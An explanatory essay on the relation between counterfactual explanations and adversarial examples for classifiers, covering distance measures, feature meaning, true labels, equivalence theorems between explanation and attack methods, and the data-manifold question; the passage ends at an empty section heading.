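# Adversarial perturbations as counterfactual explanations: the case against them and the replies

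## Background: one search that yields both explanations and attacks

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states what would have had to be different to get the opposite decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, is refused a loan, and learns that the lender would have approved it at an income of £45,000.

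An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a computer system misjudges it, although nothing that matters to a person has changed. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a famous one from a photograph of a panda by shifting each pixel value by no more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. An image-recognition network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture. The network labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

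The sentence about income seems to explain the refusal, but the altered pixels do not seem to explain why the first picture was classified as a panda. Yet the same procedure produces both, by finding the nearest input to the original that gets a different output. Wachter and colleagues noticed this and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", a description that others have since disputed.

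### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function, usually learned from data, that assigns each input to one of several classes. Most classifiers first compute a number for a class, the score, and the score settles the class. Take an invented lender whose classifier uses only two features: income in tens of thousands of pounds, $x_1$, and years in the present job, $x_2$. The score is

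$$s = 2x_1 + x_2 - 11$$

and the lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with £30,000 and two years in the job scores 6 + 2 − 11 = −3, which means a refusal. On a chart with income along the bottom and years up the side, the applicants who score exactly zero lie on a straight line. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another.

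The gradient of the score lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. Here it is (2, 1) for every applicant, because the score is a weighted sum plus a constant. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a nonlinear step after each, so its boundary can bend and its gradient can differ from one input to the next. A computer can still calculate the gradient at any input quickly, using the same method used to train the network.

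The refused applicant's distance from the boundary depends on how one measures the perturbation, which is the difference between the original input and the altered one. Three measures are common, and each gives a different nearest accepted input in this example.

| Measure | What it counts | Nearest accepted applicant | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | £45,000, 2 years | 1.5 |
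| L2 | straight-line length | £42,000, 2.6 years | about 1.34 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | £40,000, 3 years | 1 |

The L1 row reproduces the sentence about the loan, in which income rises to £45,000 and nothing else changes. L-infinity spreads the change over both features because it counts only the largest change, so the other feature can change by up to the same amount without adding to the distance. The answer also depends on the units. If the lender had recorded income in single pounds, a rise of £15,000 would count as 15,000 and three more years as 3, and the L1 answer would switch to "stay in your job until you have five years". Wachter and colleagues deal with this by dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies across the data. They prefer L1 because it tends to change few features, as the table shows,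 and people can follow such an explanation.

### The optimisation problem

In its simplest form the search is a minimisation with one condition attached:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is a candidate altered input, $d$ is the chosen distance and $f$ gives the class. A common variant asks for a particular class instead of any other class. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) write the problem this way for explanations and note that practitioners still widely use this basic version. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already posed the problem for images. They minimise the L2 length of the perturbation $r$ on condition that $x + r$ falls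 in the chosen class and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Apart from the pixel range, the two statements differ only in notation.

The condition is awkward to work with. As an input varies, the class stays constant and then jumps, so it gives no indication of which way to move. The score does vary smoothly, and Wachter and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty on the score:

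$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

In this formula, $f_w(x')$ is the score rather than the class, as it was before, $w$ is the classifier's trained weights, and $y'$ is the desired score. The squared term grows with the gap between $f_w(x')$ and $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that gap counts relative to distance. Taken literally, the maximum over $\lambda$ makes the penalty infinite unless the score equals $y'$, so only an $x'$ with exactly that score can be a solution. In practice, the authors solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the score is close enough to $y'$.

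Gradient descent finds each solution by taking many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total fastest. Training uses the same method to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

In the invented lender example, the target score is zero and the distance is the squared L2 length. The search starts at the applicant's own record, where the distance is zero. The first steps raise income and years together, income twice as fast, because the gradient of the score is (2, 1). The distance term grows as $x'$ moves away from the record, and the steps stop where raising the score further would add more to that term than it would take off the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the search stops at £34,000 and 2.2 years, with a score of −2. With $\lambda$ at 1, it stops at £40,000 and 2.5 years, with a score of −0.5, and with $\lambda$ at 10 the score is about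 −0.06. As $\lambda$ grows, the stopping point approaches £42,000 and 2.6 years, the L2 row of the table.

For a neural network, the objective has many local minima, and descent can settle in a poor one. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, or present several results as alternative explanations. Szegedy and colleagues also use a penalty, but they put the adjustable weight on the distance, so lowering that weight has the effect of raising $\lambda$.

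Neither group can guarantee that it has found the smallest possible change. Artelt and colleagues survey mathematical results on the problem and find that, for most kinds of classifier, computing the nearest change exactly is computationally hard, meaning that an efficient general method probably does not exist. Decision trees are among the exceptions. The "nearest" input in this literature is therefore usually the nearest one that a search found. Still, *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes variations on the formula as the typical way to generate counterfactual explanations.

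### Where the two ideas come from

The explanatory side comes from philosophy. David Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the sentence that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. He took this to mean that kangaroos topple over in the possible states of affairs where they lack tails and which otherwise resemble ours as much as that allows (quoted in Arregui's survey *Counterfactuals*, 2025). A world in which tailless kangaroos get about on crutches is further from ours and does not count. Philosophers usually say that "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits Robert Stalnaker with developing the approach at about the same time as Lewis and cites an earlier statement by William Todd in 1964.

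The hard part is defining what makes one world closer than another. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity, and Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that Lewis himself saw this notion as the weak spot of the theory. The search problem replaces similarity with a number, $d(x, x')$, which makes closeness computable but leaves the choice of measure just as open, as the three rows of the table show.

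Lewis also used counterfactuals to analyse causation. On his simplest account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers now agree that this version needs repair, but Freiesleben attributes most of the explanatory force of counterfactual explanations to their link with causation. Wachter and colleagues also draw on the theory of knowledge. They argue that if someone would not believe *p* if *q* were false, then *q* explains the belief, whether or not *q* has anything to do with the truth of *p*. If a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust but is not evidence of trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision describes the lender's classifier, not who repays loans.

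A second source was research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that people explain why one event happened rather than another, even when the question doesn't mention the alternative. For example, asking why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed is different from asking why she opened the door rather than the window. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer must name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes this rule as the Difference Condition. Lipton also thought such questions make sense only when the two histories are largely similar, so that the difference stands out. Keeping $x'$ close to $x$ is one way to meet this requirement.

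An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure. The court added that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

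Computer vision researchers had assumed that a network which recognises a picture will also recognise pictures that differ from it only slightly. Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples when they tested this assumption. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, their search found a misclassified image that was very hard to tell from the original. They altered randomly selected photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

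A comparison with random noise shows that the size of the change did not cause the errors. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise made them hardly readable to people. Perturbations from the search, about one-sixteenth the size, brought accuracy down to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data. Security researchers developed a similar technique in the same year while studying how an attacker might evade a deployed detector. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to alter samples until support vector machines and neural networks failed to detect them.

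The effect persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from pairs of inputs that look identical to people but receive different outputs.

### Inputs that could occur and inputs that could not

Lewis's worlds must be possible, but the formula doesn't require $x'$ to be. Wachter and colleagues got an impossible $x'$ with only three features. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Then they searched for the nearest change that would bring each prediction to the average. For a black student with earlier grades of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, the plain squared distance gave 3.5, 28.1 and a race of −0.3. They then restricted race to 0 or 1 and put the features on comparable scales, and the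 answer became 3.4, 33.4 and a race of 0. This second answer is informative because it shows that the prediction depends on the student's race. The first satisfied the formula just as well, but no student could have a race of −0.3.

The data distribution describes how likely each input is in the setting the classifier was trained for. A race of −0.3 has probability zero under it. The data manifold is the region where natural inputs are thought to lie. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) explains a manifold as a smooth curve or surface generalised to any number of dimensions. The surface of a cylinder is in three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. The manifold hypothesis is that data with many features lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

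The gap is very large for images. A colour picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual size. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated ImageNet's intrinsic dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. (Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and raises it further in higher dimensions.) Their estimate was 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted, and 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, which have 784 pixels each. The method gave roughly the right answer on artificial images whose true dimension they had capped at ten. They still call the hypothesis controversial for natural images, and concede that nobody can be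 sure a set of photographs resembles a sample from a manifold.

If the manifold hypothesis is even roughly right, a photograph can change in a few dozen ways and remain a natural photograph, and in some 150,000 ways that take it off the manifold. The search does not distinguish between the two kinds of change. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images arise when the search leaves the manifold and ends slightly outside the "space of real-images". A small change to an applicant's income, by contrast, nearly always produces another plausible applicant.

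The panda network labels the altered picture "gibbon", and that is a fact about the network. *P$^2$CE* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, therefore dismisses absurd scenarios too quickly when it excludes them on the ground that they contain no relevant information about the model. The statement "had the pixels been these, the label would have been gibbon" is as true as the one about the £45,000. If both statements are true and the same search finds them, why does only one seem to explain the decision?

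## How counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are told apart

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation a counterfactual by a different name, but added that the standard attacks all use the wrong distance measure. Most attacks spread small changes over many features, whereas people can only follow an explanation that changes a few. Separately, they suspected that attacks end at impossible inputs. Others have since distinguished the two by the meaning of the features or the true class of the altered input instead.

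### Distance

The evidence that distance matters comes from the small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. The table shows what would bring five students' predictions to the average score of zero. Each entry gives the grade average, the exam score and race (0 for white, 1 for black). The column headings give the original predictions.

| | Student 1 (0.17) | Student 2 (0.54) | Student 3 (−0.77) | Student 4 (−0.83) | Student 5 (−0.57) |
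|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
| Plain squared L2 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
| Plain squared L2, race held to 0 or 1 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Weighted L1, race held to 0 or 1 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

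Under the plain squared distance, a change of one exam point counts as much as a change from black to white. One exam point hardly moves the prediction, so the search leaves the exam score almost unchanged and alters race and the grade average instead, giving race values such as 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. Attacks on images usually cap each value at the ends of its range. Doing so here would rule out −0.4 but still allow 0.3 and 0.9. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer answer. This made every race value possible, but the search still gave impossible grade averages, including 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another.

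Rescaling the features fixed the grades. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To compute it, take the feature's median over the data, list how far each person is from that median, and take the median of the list. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. Their median income is £30,000, and they are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000 away from it, so the MAD is £10,000 and a rise of £15,000 costs 1.5. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about £25,000, mostly because of the one high earner. Wachter and colleagues chose the median version because outliers affect it less.

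According to the last row of the table, student 1 would have an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0, and student 3 would have one with a score of 33.5 if he or she were white. The grade average never changes. Race changes for both black students, which shows that the network's predictions for them depend on race. Race stays the same for the three white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that it made no difference to their predictions, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts that a prediction depends on.

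The choice of distance only partly explains why the final answers make sense. Without the restriction on race, the weighted L1 search still returned races of 0.1 and 0.2. Someone had to specify which values race can take, and no choice of distance provides that information.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that explanations should change few features but deny that this is enough. Their counterexample is an attack that changes a single pixel. No change to a picture could be sparser, but it doesn't explain why the network gave the picture its original label. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to find such a pixel with an evolutionary search that needs only the network's output probabilities. The pixel's color can change by any amount, so a person can often see the difference.

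Browne and Swift overstate the case when they write that one pixel is enough "in the majority of cases". The attack succeeded on 68.36% of test images in one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. For the original version, *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%, depending on the network. On ImageNet the rate was 16.04%. But the objection doesn't depend on a majority, because if sparse changes can be as baffling as dense ones even occasionally, then sparsity isn't what makes a change explanatory.

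L1 distance, which Wachter and colleagues prefer in a weighted form, is a poor way to tell counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Shifting all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by one brightness step gives an L1 distance of 150,528 steps. Replacing one pixel completely gives at most 765, because a pixel has three colour values and each can move by at most 255 steps. Leaving the weights aside, the one-pixel image is about 200 times closer to the original, but it explains no more than the other image.

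A defender of the distance claim could answer that any sum over pixels is a poor measure for pictures, and that a good measure would match human perception. Freiesleben considers measuring distance on the more abstract features that a network computes in its later layers. He leaves whether this would help as an empirical question, but gives two reasons for doubt. First, some of those features respond to several unrelated things, so distances measured on them may mean little. Second, the best-known adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so a distance that matched human judgement would also rate them as very close. I think the second reason is close to decisive, because a search using the improved distance would still find those images.

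Other papers distinguish the two by whether a person can notice the change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) says the key difference is that attacks on undefended networks often produce imperceptible noise instead of meaningful changes. *Counterfactual Training* bases a training method on the same idea. From each counterfactual search, it takes the most altered input whose change still counts as small and uses it as an adversarial example, so each search supplies both counterfactuals and adversarial examples for training. But defining adversarial examples by imperceptibility excludes too much. Freiesleben mentions a sticker that makes image-recognition software report a toaster, which is plainly an attack even though anyone can see the sticker.

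The aims of the person running the search do not help distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples either. A loan applicant may want a counterfactual in order to deceive the lender, and an attacker may want a realistic input to avoid suspicion. Freiesleben argues that a definition should not depend on such aims. If it did, the same altered input would be an explanation when one person computed it and an attack when another did.

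### The meaning of the features

Browne and Swift hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically the same and differ only in what the numbers stand for. The search that produces them treats income and the redness of a pixel alike, as numbers in a list. An applicant can understand "Your income was too low", but "This pixel was not red enough" does not help someone who asks why a network labelled a picture "building". The things a person would mention are spread over many pixels, which differ from picture to picture, so changing pixels one by one or all together does not identify them.

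This account doesn't require the features to be good reasons. If a counterfactual shows that a hiring decision depended on the applicant's race, it explains the decision and gives grounds for rejecting it.

One suggested remedy is to run the search on a network's internal features instead of its pixels. Browne and Swift invent an example in which hidden neuron 41435 generally responds to hubcaps. The network labelled a picture "building" when that neuron's activation was 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This would be a counterfactual explanation in terms that people understand, if the neuron really tracks hubcaps. In 2020, the evidence that neurons track such concepts was mixed. Researchers had found a neuron that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

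A table of meaningful features can yield adversarial examples as well as counterfactual explanations, so the meaning of the features can't be what distinguishes the two. In Freiesleben's loan example, an online form asks for age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and the bank's classifier rejects an applicant. One counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have accepted her with €5,000 more salary a year and one loan fewer. But she could also get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. The altered form is an adversarial example, even though "number of pets" is as easy to understand as "salary".

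Researchers have developed attacks of this kind. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) observes that an expert reviewing a record looks mainly at the features they consider important. It weights each feature by how likely the expert is to examine it, and measures how perceptible an attack is by the weighted size of the changes. Minimising that measure steers the changes towards features the expert is less likely to check. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) rejects the advice to alter only the less important features, but both papers assume that meaningful features can be attacked.

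Images provide counterexamples in the other direction, because counterfactual explanations can also change pixels that have no meaning individually. Freiesleben reproduces counterfactuals for handwritten digits in which the line at the lower left makes the difference between a six and a five. These examples suggest that the network relies on the same stroke as a person would. He compares them with adversarial examples in which random dots around a zero make a network classify it as a five. These also change the brightness of individually meaningless pixels.

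Browne and Swift could accommodate the digit example by saying that the stroke has a meaning even though its pixels do not. Their criterion would then apply to the change as a whole, which seems better. The pet example is harder to accommodate, because "with two more pets on the form, you would have got the loan" is clear and tells the applicant something true about the classifier. So their criterion can separate results that people understand from results that they don't, but some of the results that people understand are attacks.

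### The true label

Freiesleben looks for the difference in whether the classifier is right about the altered input. He defines three kinds of input, where $f(x)$ is the class that the classifier assigns to $x$ and $y(x)$ is the true label:

- An *alternative* to $x$ is any input $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative for which the distance $d(x, x')$ is as small as possible.
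- An *adversarial* is an alternative with $d(x, x') < \epsilon$ that the classifier gets wrong, so that $f(x') \neq y(x')$. The attacker chooses the limit $\epsilon$.

A counterfactual explanation is then a presentation of a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand, and an adversarial example is a depiction of an adversarial. These definitions are compatible with what is right in Browne and Swift's account, since a list of pixel values may be a counterfactual that nobody can present understandably.

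The invented lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and has two years in the job. Suppose that people in fact repay exactly when they earn at least £40,000, however long they have been in the job. The nearest accepted applicant by L1 distance earns £45,000 and has two years in the job. This input is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example, because the applicant would repay. An applicant with £30,000 and five years also gets a score of zero and a loan, but would not repay. This input is an adversarial example if $\epsilon$ is large enough to include it. If the lender had recorded income in single pounds, this input would also be the nearest accepted one, and therefore a counterfactual. The choice of units can therefore decide whether the two classes overlap.

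To show that counterfactuals and adversarials are nevertheless different classes, Freiesleben imagines a perfect image classifier, one that gives the true label to every input that has one. For a picture of a 3, a search can still find the nearest picture with a different label, perhaps a 9 that looks rather like the original 3. That 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial, because an adversarial must be misclassified and this classifier is never wrong. A classifier can therefore have counterfactuals without having any adversarials.

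The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that an adversarial example must be misclassified. *Counterfactual Training* explicitly drops that premise and defines adversarial examples by how small the change is. On that definition, even a perfect classifier could have adversarial examples wherever the true class changes over a tiny distance, as it might between a sloppy 3 and a sloppy 9. Freiesleben defends the premise on the grounds that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, since it offers no way to attack the system. This seems right for attacks, and the premise also fits the examples of the law students and the lender, where "imperceptible" has no obvious meaning but "wrong" usually does.

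Under Freiesleben's definitions, the loan applicant's claim to have two pets is adversarial because it is irrelevant, assuming that pets have no bearing on repayment. The claim is also false, but the lie is only her means of getting the pets onto the form. If she really adopted two animals, the form would be true and the classifier would still be wrong to accept her. If she lied about her salary instead, the bank would still lose money, but the classifier could be right about the record it was given, because somebody with that salary would repay. The false salary would therefore be fraud but not an adversarial example.

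Inputs without a true label are a more serious difficulty. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have none, because experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic, and that such inputs cannot be adversarials. A law student with a race of −0.3 has no true first-year grade. By Freiesleben's definitions, that record is a counterfactual and cannot be an adversarial, even though it is the sort of result that made people distrust the search. He can still argue that it is not a counterfactual *explanation*, because nobody could understand it.

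Browne and Swift argue that when a bank or a court uses a classifier to decide who gets credit or parole, the output determines the answer, and there is no independent truth for it to match. By contrast, the statement "this digit is a 6" is right or wrong whatever the network outputs. If they are right, no loan decision could be a misclassification, and the pets would not be an adversarial example either. One answer is to define the true label as whether the applicant would repay. That is a fact about the world, but a lender never observes it for the people it refuses.

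Freiesleben concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and that attacks on images reach misclassified inputs "more or less by accident", since the search doesn't require an error. He attributes this to the classes being far apart in image data while the training pictures cover very little of the space, so a nearby input with a different label is likely to be one the network never learned to handle. He proposes replacing the true label with a causal test, in which an adversarial example comes from a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the output. The test works well for the pet example, but it requires at least part of a causal model of the domain, and he doubts that causal models are a suitable way to describe pixels at all.

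Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, do not use the true label. They require both kinds of input to be close to the original and to receive the target class. Such an input is a counterfactual explanation if its probability under the data distribution is above a threshold, and an adversarial example if it is below. This reverses the classification of both hard cases. The student with a race of −0.3 has probability zero and becomes an adversarial example. The applicant with two extra pets is an ordinary customer and becomes a counterfactual explanation, which is the wrong classification for anyone worried about fraud.

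Freiesleben adds a criterion he considers less important: a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose the applicant the lender refused is a woman, and the classifier ignores gender. If the lender told her it would accept a man with £45,000 and two years in the job, the statement would be true, but she would conclude that her gender had counted against her. Requiring the smallest possible change rules out irrelevant changes, such as the change of gender. An attacker doesn't have this reason to keep the change small and may prefer a larger one, because inputs well past the boundary tend to fool other classifiers too.

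Applied strictly, this criterion would disqualify most published counterfactuals for neural networks, because the usual searches cannot guarantee the smallest change. Freiesleben allows that a counterfactual with a slightly larger change may still be a relevant explanation. Wachter and colleagues are less strict, and recommend several different counterfactuals over the single closest one when that one involves something the person cannot change.

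### Equivalence of the methods

None of these criteria mentions how the search works, and two groups have compared the searches directly. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that some methods for explanation and some methods for attack give the same answer under certain conditions. They assume a linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, or a network that is close to linear near the input. They also put the adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the distance, so a small $\lambda$ here does what a large one does in Wachter and colleagues' formula. With squared L2 distance and a target score $t$, the change that Wachter's method makes simplifies to

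$$\delta = \frac{t - s(x)}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, treats the score as linear around the current input, steps to the point where it should reach zero, and repeats this until the class changes. For a score that really is linear, a single step does it:

$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Both changes point along $w$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. They become identical when the target score is zero and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. A third method, the Carlini and Wagner attack, moves the input by $cw$, where $c$ is a constant, and matches the other two when $c = (t - s(x))/\lVert w \rVert^2$.

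For the lender, $w$ is (2, 1), its squared length is 5, and the refused applicant scores −3. DeepFool therefore adds 3/5 of (2, 1) to the applicant's record, which gives the nearest accepted applicant by L2 distance, at £42,000 and 2.6 years. Wachter's method with $\lambda = 1$ stops about 0.22 short of that point.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far apart the answers can be when the conditions hold only approximately. For Wachter's method and DeepFool, the limit is

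$$\left\lVert \left(I - \frac{ww^{\top}}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2}\right)\frac{t - s(x)}{\lambda} + \frac{s(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, I \right\rVert_p \lVert w \rVert_p$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $p$ selects the measure of length. The limit is smaller for inputs near the decision boundary and for classifiers with small gradients. It can also be very loose. For the refused applicant with $\lambda = 1$ and L2 length it comes to about 5.4, against a real gap of 0.22.

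Another theorem concerns methods that search through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data from a short code. C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and NAE, an attack, both look for the smallest change to the code that changes the resulting record's class. If they use the same generative model and may change every feature, their objectives are identical, and the distance between their answers is at most $L(r_C + r_N)$. The terms $r_C$ and $r_N$ are how far each method had to search in the space of codes, and $L$ is an upper bound on how much the record changes per unit of change in the code.

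Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these results on three real data sets: 48,842 people from the census-based Adult data, 10,000 defendants from the COMPAS criminal justice data, and 1,000 German credit applications. No gap exceeded its limit, but the limits are so loose that this is weak evidence of similarity. They also compared the methods directly, which is more informative. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages for neural networks were as follows.

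| Attack | Wachter's method, COMPAS | Wachter's method, Adult | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

How a method searches predicts its results much better than whether it is meant to explain or attack. Wachter's method, which explains, and DeepFool, which attacks, both follow gradients and produce very similar results. The results of C-CHVAE, an explanation method that uses a generative model, are just as close to those of NAE, an attack that also uses one.

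Pawelczyk and colleagues used L2 distance throughout "to facilitate a fair comparison", so their results do not refute what Wachter and colleagues said about distance. With L1 distance, Wachter's method would give the refused applicant a counterfactual of £45,000 and two years, while DeepFool would still give £42,000 and 2.6 years. The theorems show that the methods coincide when they use the same distance. They do not affect Freiesleben's distinction, because Pawelczyk and colleagues count an input as adversarial if an attack method produced it, without checking whether the classifier is wrong about it. They do ask whether lenders who issue counterfactual explanations are helping people to trick the lenders' models.

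In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) apply Freiesleben's criterion to that question. They imagine a bank where a classifier makes recommendations and human experts decide. An applicant who follows an explanation and applies again needs to convince the experts, so a change that only flips the classifier's output is useless to her. Leemann and colleagues call any close input that flips the output "recourse", whether or not it is the closest. On this definition every adversarial example is also recourse, and the useful cases are those where the experts agree with the classifier's new output.

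Leemann and colleagues had no real experts to consult for every altered record, so they simulated a panel. The simulated panel found the five most similar people in data reserved for the purpose, comparing only selected features, and took a majority vote. They then ran three explanation methods and three attacks on four data sets, including law school admissions. If the panel refused an altered record, the applicant could retry up to five times, increasing the change by 10% in the same direction each time.

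The attacks did not reliably produce adversarial examples. DiCE, a method that looks for several different explanations, and PGD, an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient within a fixed distance, usually convinced the panel most often. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool often did better than Wachter's method. This is probably because explanation methods look for the smallest change and stop just past the classifier's boundary, where the panel may still disagree, while attacks tend to make larger changes. This counts somewhat against Freiesleben's lesser criterion, since the closest input is often not the one that convinces the panel.

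Leemann and colleagues also varied the distance, adding a larger penalty for changing features that probably had no bearing on the true label. This helped slightly, but on the admissions data the differences were not statistically significant. The classifier mattered more. When they trained it with a quarter of the labels wrong, its accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, yet the panel accepted the altered records less often across data sets and methods. More accurate classifiers and adversarially trained ones produced fewer adversarial results. The panel was only a simulation, and all four data sets were tables, so the result may not carry over to images. For tables, at least, whether the search returns sound advice or an adversarial example depends more on how well the classifier has learned the task than on the distance or the method's purpose.

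## Whether minimally perturbed inputs are unnatural

Wachter and colleagues suspected that attacks end outside the space of real images, so they concluded that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world" as well as being close to the original. Much of the later literature expresses the same suspicion as "adversarial examples are off the manifold". Testing it requires a definition of "unnatural" and a way to find where the natural images are.

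### Four senses of "unnatural"

An altered input can be improbable under the data distribution, off the data manifold, physically impossible, or odd to a human eye. It can have some of these properties without the others, as the example of a handwritten seven shows. Suppose a scanner produces 28-by-28-pixel images with brightness between 0 and 1, and every image in the collection has a perfectly black border.

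| Altered seven | Improbable | Off the manifold | Impossible | Odd to the eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, but at a very rare slant | yes | no | no | no |
| One border pixel at 0.01 instead of 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| One pixel at −0.01, which a screen shows as black | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Crossed with a bar, seen by someone who never crosses a seven | no | no | no | yes |

If natural inputs lie exactly on the manifold, everything off it has probability zero. Stutz, Hein and Schiele make this point in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Some of its background pixels never vary, so an attack that changes one of them produces an image that could not have come from the distribution. But an improbable input isn't necessarily off the manifold, because natural inputs can also be rare, like the slanted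 seven.

Camera noise gives the manifold of photographs some thickness. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, the probability density of a noise pattern depends only on its length. An adversarial perturbation shorter than ordinary camera noise is then no less probable than the particular pattern the camera added. The chance that the camera produces any pattern that flips the output is still very small. For small perturbations of photographs, then, "improbable" describes the whole set of adversarial inputs better than it describes any one of them.

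Some definitions combine different senses of "unnatural". Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an attack natural if it stays on the manifold and people can perceive it, and unnatural if it leaves the manifold and people cannot perceive it. This works for tiny perturbations, but heavy static over a photograph fits neither category because it is off the manifold and clearly visible.

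### Why the search leaves the manifold

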